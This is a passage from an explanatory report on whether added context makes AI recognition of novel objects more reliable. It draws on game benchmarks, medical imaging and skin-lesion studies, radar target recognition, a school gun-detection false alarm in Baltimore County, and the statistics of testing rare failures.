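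Context that people write in advance can be much less dependable. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score was 0% with and without the harness. The model could therefore read the frames and play well when given the right strategy, but such help may do little when a new case calls for a different one.

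### Exploration and noisy readings

These games are easier in some ways than identifying an animal or a radar signal. If 1,024 rules could explain what a player sees, and the outcome of each move rules out half of those remaining, only one rule is left after ten moves. This works because the player can choose moves that separate the possibilities, and because the same move in the same position always has the same result.

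Now suppose the player sees the outcome through a sensor that reports the wrong one 20% of the time. Each report then provides at most

$$1 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

of information instead of 1 bit. Finding the right rule takes about 36 moves at best, and the player can never be completely certain.

A recognition system often gets only one reading and can't choose the next. If drones and birds are equally common, and one produces a given radar reading four times as often as the other, the best answer is right 80% of the time. A model that reasons better may reach that limit but can't exceed it without more evidence. A game also shows the effect of every move and ends the level when the player succeeds, while software that labels a rat-kangaroo in the forest as a fox gets no signal that it was wrong.

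ARC Prize says that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Some evidence on messier tasks comes from a test by the company Artificial Analysis, in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing scenes with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6 Astra, which had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, scored 46.1 out of 100. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0, but no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

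However, the low scores are weak evidence of poor recognition. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and the persistent problem was grasping objects. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's successes from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 without any change to the model.

A sharp photograph of an unlisted animal is a more promising case than a faint radar return. The photograph may contain everything an expert would need to identify the animal. If so, the system lacks only the knowledge of what that animal looks like, which text or reference pictures can supply.

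### Identifying things with names, notes and reference pictures

Changing only the candidate names can make a large difference to a model's error rate. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' test on mislabelled ImageNet photographs, the best model that compares pictures with names mistook about half of the unfamiliar objects for known classes when the extra candidate names were generated, but only 6% when they were the correct ones.

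The ranger doesn't know the correct names in advance, but a complete list of the region's mammals would contain the right one for nearly every mammal on camera. With the list, the model can identify an animal from a class that would otherwise be novel, provided it has learned enough about the animal to connect its name with its appearance. If it hasn't, the ranger would also have to add a description or a labelled picture.

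Notes from earlier cases can also help. The software company Agno tested this on public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 with notes from the stronger GPT-5.6, while producing a third as much text per game. The results suggest that a model can use a solution it couldn't have found alone, but they come from a vendor, anyone can study the games in advance, and playing a game isn't the same as identifying an object. Similarly, once an expert has identified the first rat-kangaroo, a note with a picture might be enough for a model to identify the next one.

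Larger collections of notes or reference pages need a search step, called retrieval. The system compares the photograph with its reference pictures, picks the most similar ones and adds them to the request with their descriptions. The model then chooses between a few pages instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Whether this helps depends on how often the search finds the right page. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time without any pages, 90% of the time when the right page is among those retrieved, and 40% of the time when all the pages show other animals. If the search succeeds for a share $r$ of the photographs, accuracy is

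$$A = 0.9r + 0.4(1-r)$$

Accuracy rises to 80% when $r$ is 80%, but falls to 50% when $r$ is 20%, which is worse than giving the model no pages. The break-even point is an $r$ of 40%.

The search is most likely to fail on the photographs the ranger most needs help with. It usually compares features from a trained network, and if that network gives a rat-kangaroo the same features as a fox, the search will retrieve pages about foxes. The model then receives text that supports its mistake. Choosing pages by location avoids this problem because a list of local species doesn't depend on how the animal looks in the photograph, but the list would leave out a non-local animal such as an escaped wallaby.

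## Does context make high-stakes identification more reliable?

A ranger can correct a mislabeled rat-kangaroo later, but a doctor who trusts a wrong "benign" label or a police officer who trusts a wrong "gun" label may act before anyone notices the mistake. To show that context makes such high-stakes identifications safer, researchers would have to test the same system with and without context, at a site or under conditions absent from its training data. They would also have to count the errors that hurt people, because those errors can become more common even as average accuracy rises. Medical studies come closest to making these comparisons.

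### Patient records at unfamiliar hospitals

Hospital records contain information that a scan may not show, such as a patient's age, medical history and laboratory results. Developers often turn these records into a list of numbers and join it to the image features, as researchers did with place and time in the camera-trap experiments.

External tests of adding context show small gains. *Incremental Value and Cross-Center Validation of Pretreatment Tri-Modal Ultrasound Deep Learning* describes a system that uses three kinds of ultrasound image to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. The researchers tested it on two external groups of patients, first with the images alone and then with age, tumour size and stage, and laboratory markers added. In the two groups combined, the extra information raised the AUROC by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval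 0.8 to 2.4) to 93.5%. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.3%, or 18 fewer errors per 1,000 patients. In the second group alone, the interval for the AUROC gain ran from −0.1 to 3.4 points, so the benefit there could be zero. The system predicts how a known tumour will respond to treatment, which is a different task from identifying one.

A test on brain scans found a larger gain but is less reliable. After radiotherapy, treatment effects can look like a growing tumour. *A self-supervised multimodal deep learning approach to differentiate post-radiotherapy progression from pseudoprogression* reports an AUROC on external data of 71.7% from scans alone, 72.7% from clinical data alone and 75.3% from both. Sensitivity, the share of growing tumours the system detected, rose from 54.5% with scans alone to 72.7% with both. Those percentages match 6 and 8 patients out of 11, so the improvement may come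 from two patients.

Moving a model to a new hospital can reduce its accuracy by far more than these additions improve it. One model for detecting a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's largest artery, fell from an AUROC of 86% to 67% at an external hospital, according to the review *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*. Further training on local data raised it only to 74%.

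Patient records may add little because the image already contains much of the same information. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities* cites several high-quality studies in which models using only images did as well as or better than models that also had clinical variables. It suggests that networks may infer age and sex from the scan. If so, the record adds almost no new information about the label, and theory predicts no gain. Clinical variables are still informative by themselves, since a model with 35 of them and no image reached 83.9% accuracy across several hospitals. They could matter more when a scan is poor or unavailable.

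In *Evidence-Guided Multimodal Risk Prediction Framework for Severe COVID-19 Outcomes*, adding measurements such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation to chest scans raised the model's AUROC for predicting severe illness only from 77.2% to 78.2%. The paper gives a similar explanation for this small gain.

In other cases, most of the model's performance comes from the added information. *What are you looking at?* tested models that receive a chest X-ray together with a clinical report. The text alone gave AUROCs of 92% to 94%, the X-ray alone 63% to 68%, and the best combination 96.6%. If a doctor wrote the report after looking at the X-ray, the text may already contain the diagnosis. A model that relies on that text can score well but won't help a doctor who needs an answer before anyone has written the report.

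Averaging these gains into one figure for the benefit of context would be a mistake. The review *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that studies combining scans with other data differ in their patients, outcomes and validation methods.

### Skin diseases that aren't on the list

A 2019 skin-diagnosis competition tested whether context helps systems handle a class absent from the official training data. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) gave teams 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, including ordinary moles and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The official test had 8,238 images, 2,047 of which belonged to none of the eight classes, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. Teams could enter one system that used only images and another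 that also used the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body.

*Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning entry in both contests. The team first trained several networks on images, then froze them and trained an additional part that combined the image features with the patient record. To teach the system an "unknown" class, they added 353 pictures from a web search, including warts, cysts and healthy skin.

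| Measure | Images only | Images and records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity, cross-validation | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| Mean sensitivity, official test | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| AUROC for melanoma, official test | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| AUROC for the unknown class, official test | 77.5% | 61.2% |

Mean sensitivity is the share of each class that the system labels correctly, averaged over the classes. In cross-validation, the researchers repeatedly held back a fifth of the training images for testing, so these tests contained only the eight known classes. Adding records improved mean sensitivity in cross-validation, but the gain disappeared on the official test, and the system became much worse at recognising when a lesion belonged to none of the eight classes.

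Gessert and colleagues think missing values are the likely cause. Their pictures of unknown conditions came without patient records, so the network could learn that a blank record means "unknown". They had foreseen this and erased each of the three values at random in 10% of training examples. But independent erasures blank all three values in only one known lesion in 1,000, whereas every unknown lesion in the training data had all three blank. Some known lesions had incomplete records to begin with, which weakens this cue a little, but any value that remained still showed that the lesion belonged to a known class. If the network learned this cue, an unlisted disease with a complete record will look like a listed one.

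In the official results, the records also lowered sensitivity for melanoma from 59.4% to 54.5%, and the share of other lesions wrongly called melanoma from 3.8% to 2.4%. The AUROC hardly changed, so the records seem mainly to have made the system less likely to classify lesions as melanoma. A developer could compensate by lowering the threshold, but would first have to notice the change.

This evidence comes from one 2019 entry, whose two official submissions didn't combine exactly the same set of trained networks. A team with records for its unknown examples might avoid the problem. Still, cross-validation had suggested that records would help, and it couldn't have revealed the damage because its data included no unknown diseases.

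The same limit applies to more favourable results. *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning and fusion of patient metadata* reports that adding patient records raised the share of benign lesions correctly identified from 63.2% to 74.5%, while cancer detection stayed at 99.7%. That could spare many patients a needless appointment, but the training and test images were split from the same data. *GraphDerm* (2025) also finds that records improve results on the ISIC 2019 images, but lists external validation on patients as a remaining step.

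A wrong record can do more harm than a missing one, because nothing marks it as unreliable. Suppose an image leaves melanoma and a harmless mole equally likely, and the patient's true age favours melanoma by 4 to 1. The system should estimate the probability of melanoma at 80%. If a clerk mistypes the age and the wrong value favours a mole by 9 to 1, the estimate drops to 10%. These odds are invented, but developers can measure the real effect by swapping records between test patients and counting how many cancers the system then misses.

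### Comparing a lesion with the patient's other lesions

Doctors looking for skin cancer can examine the whole patient, and a large spot is weaker evidence of cancer on someone who has many large spots. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of context in the winning system from a later ISIC competition. A ring of cameras photographs the patient's whole skin, and software crops an image of each visible lesion. The system receives that image, measurements of the lesion's colour and shape, basic facts about the patient, and comparisons with the patient's other lesions, such as the lesion's area relative to the patient's average.

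The test covered 370,704 lesions from 935 patients, and 342 of the lesions were cancers. The AUROC was 96.7% with the comparisons and 95.6% without them, a statistically significant difference. This gain of about one point would noticeably reduce doctors' workload. With the comparisons, finding 80% of the cancers would mean examining about 51 lesions for each cancer found, rather than 73, or about 15 lesions per patient instead of 21.

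This is better evidence that context helps skin diagnosis than the 2019 competition was, but the evidence about new hospitals is mixed. Of the 935 test patients, 207 came from two hospitals that supplied no patients to the training data. The AUROCs of 96.7% and 95.6% pool these patients with those from familiar hospitals, so a gain at the familiar hospitals alone could produce the difference. The competitors also designed the system to use all four kinds of information, so a system designed from the start without comparisons might have had a smaller drop in AUROC.

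The basic facts about the patient include the hospital's name. In a version without pictures, these facts raised the AUROC from 94.9% to 95.7%, but part of that gain may come from differences in cancer rates between hospitals, as with the pneumonia shortcut. Comparing a patient's lesions with each other carries less of this risk because they all come from the same hospital and the same photograph.

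All these tests used existing images. A prospective study fixes the system first and then applies it to new patients. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* did this with a system that combines 18 models, four of which use age, sex, body site and image size. A result for the whole system can't show how much those variables contribute. Image size is also an odd clinical variable because it describes the camera or how staff saved the picture, and both can differ between hospitals.

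### Military vehicles in radar images

Armed forces use synthetic aperture radar because it works in darkness and through cloud. It builds an image from echoes recorded along the path of an aircraft or satellite. Much of the published research on recognising targets in these images uses MSTAR, a set of images of ten types of military vehicle. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) notes that the best networks are nearly perfect on such carefully prepared images.

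Researchers also test classifiers under changed conditions. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes "standard operating conditions", in which training and test images come from similar or identical radar settings, from "extended" ones, in which the angle, noise or vehicle's configuration differs. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes an extended test in which the training images show vehicles from 17° above the horizontal and the test images from 15°, 30° and 45°.

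The change of angle alters the picture a great deal. On flat ground, a vehicle of height $h$ casts a radar shadow of length

$$L = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

when the radar looks down at an angle $\theta$. For a vehicle 3 metres high, the shadow is 9.8 metres long at 17°, 11.2 metres at 15° and 3 metres at 45°. A network that relies on the shape of the shadow could therefore do well at 15° and fail at 45°. An average over the three angles would hide this.

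Unlisted vehicles are a separate problem. *Adaptive Residual Transformation* reports that the threshold in some earlier detectors became less accurate as the number of unknown target types grew, until the detectors could no longer filter out unknown targets. The number of unknown types in a test therefore matters. *OSAD* (2024) covers aircraft in satellite radar images, with 40 large images for training and 17 for testing. Some of its tests add one, two or three unknown types of aircraft to five known ones. Success in those tests would be weak evidence that a detector could handle many more unknown types.

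These tests vary the angle, the noise and the list of targets, but none compares the same classifier with and without context, such as information about nearby vehicles. They therefore provide no evidence on whether context helps military recognition.

Such a comparison should come before any reliance on context, because context can outweigh correct evidence from the image. Suppose a radar image favours "ambulance" over "armoured carrier" by 4 to 1, but the vehicle is in a column where 19 out of 20 vehicles are armoured carriers. Bayes' rule gives odds of 19 to 4 for an armoured carrier, or a probability of 83%. Like the location records that hid the escaped wallaby, this context improves accuracy on average, but here the mistakes endanger the people the identification was meant to protect. An opponent can also exploit the context by parking a weapon among civilian vehicles.

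### A gun alert that staff had cancelled

Even a correct judgement about context doesn't prevent harm unless it reaches the person who acts. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a packet of crisps. The county's schools use software from Omnilert that searches security-camera footage for guns, and it flagged him. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and found no weapon.

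Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
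| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The people responsible for judging the image got it right within two minutes, but police still came 17 minutes later. Omnilert's own monitoring staff had already reviewed the image and passed it on (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*), so two sets of human reviewers reached different decisions about the same alert.

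The principal did not notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds. Under the school system's rules, principals receive alerts only for their information. According to a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, quoted in The Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation.

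The alert also lost information at each step. The software produced an image with a probability, which was 90% according to the students' lawsuit. The officers responded to a report of a person with a weapon, which left out both the uncertainty and the cancellation. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of alerts once police become involved.

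Context may have contributed to the false alarm. The inspector general found that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the packet. A company spokesperson attributed the error to the way the packet was lit and other problems with the image. If the position of the hand mattered, the software used the object's surroundings as misleading evidence. It isn't clear whether the training data included hands holding crumpled packets, so the case is weak evidence of how the software handles novel objects.

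The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no racial bias, because it detects objects and doesn't use race. Allen, who is Black, and his family had questioned this. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't guarantee equal error rates, since an image classifier can learn cues that nobody intended. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates between racial groups of students.

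Most of the objects this system flags are false alarms. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools required police. Of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than 4 would need a police response. Some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the lawsuit overstates the problem when it describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Still, with so few alerts requiring police, much depends on cancelling the others reliably.

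Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling for an armed response, independently of the others. With fifteen recipients, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{15} \approx 1.5\%$$

or 15 cases per 1,000 cancelled alerts. With five recipients it would be about 5. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and hold training twice a year. A further safeguard would be to print "cancelled" across the image itself and have the precinct check the alert's current status before it sends anyone.

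Four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers on 17 November 2026 (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*; Matthews). *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation either and that they handcuffed all four boys.

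The same company's software missed a real gun in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the software was running but the gun never came into view of a connected camera. No context from those cameras could have identified the gun. A different sensor might have found it, and critics of the school's security say metal detectors probably would have. Undark also reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in places such as schools.

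### How many novel cases would prove reliability?

Suppose a developer claims that, with context, a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 novel cases. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

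After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. To lower that upper bound to 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 novel cases with no failures, about 4,700 with one failure, or about 6,300 with two.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

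The cases also have to be independent, and real collections seldom are. Suppose 3,000 test images come in 100 groups of 30, such as 30 pictures of each of 100 unfamiliar objects, and the correlation between failures within a group is 0.5. The images then provide about as much information as

$$\frac{3{,}000}{1 + (30-1)\times 0.5} \approx 194$$

independent cases. With no failures, the bound is about 1.5%, or 15 times the rate the developer wanted to rule out.

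Serious conditions are rare even when the training data includes them. In the test by Kurtansky and colleagues, which used patients already under observation at specialist centres, 91 of the 935 had a melanoma. At that rate, a test would need about 31,000 patients to include 3,000 with melanoma. For a condition absent from the training data, which might affect one patient in 10,000, it would need 30 million patients to include the same number of cases.

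Nobody has a list of everything the training data left out, so testers can't draw a random sample from it. They can only use unfamiliar things they have thought of or come across. Gessert and colleagues chose pictures of warts and cysts to stand for unknown skin conditions, but left the pictures out of their own evaluation because they didn't know whether these resembled the unknown class in the official test. Testers can also remove some known classes from the training data and treat them as novel. But somebody had already recognised and photographed those classes, and they may be easier than the ones nobody has noticed.

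Novel cases also stop being a test of how a system handles novelty once a developer has studied its failures on them and added them to the training data. If an opponent chooses the cases, as in war, earlier cases may not represent the next one, so the bound doesn't apply.

Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. Of the 370,362 lesions that Kurtansky and colleagues counted as benign or indeterminate, 369,788 had no biopsy. Doctors can't biopsy every mole, but if they and the software both missed a cancer, the test would count the software's answer as correct. With a target of 1 failure in 1,000, a few wrong reference labels can change whether the software passes.

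Showing that context itself reduces failures takes even more cases. Suppose a system without context fails on 1 in 1,000 novel cases, and that context prevents half of these failures and causes none. If testers run both versions on the same cases, the results will differ on only about 1 case in 2,000. Six such cases, all in favour of context, would be reasonable evidence, because chance alone would produce such a one-sided split only about 3% of the time. Testers would need 12,000 novel cases on average to find six.
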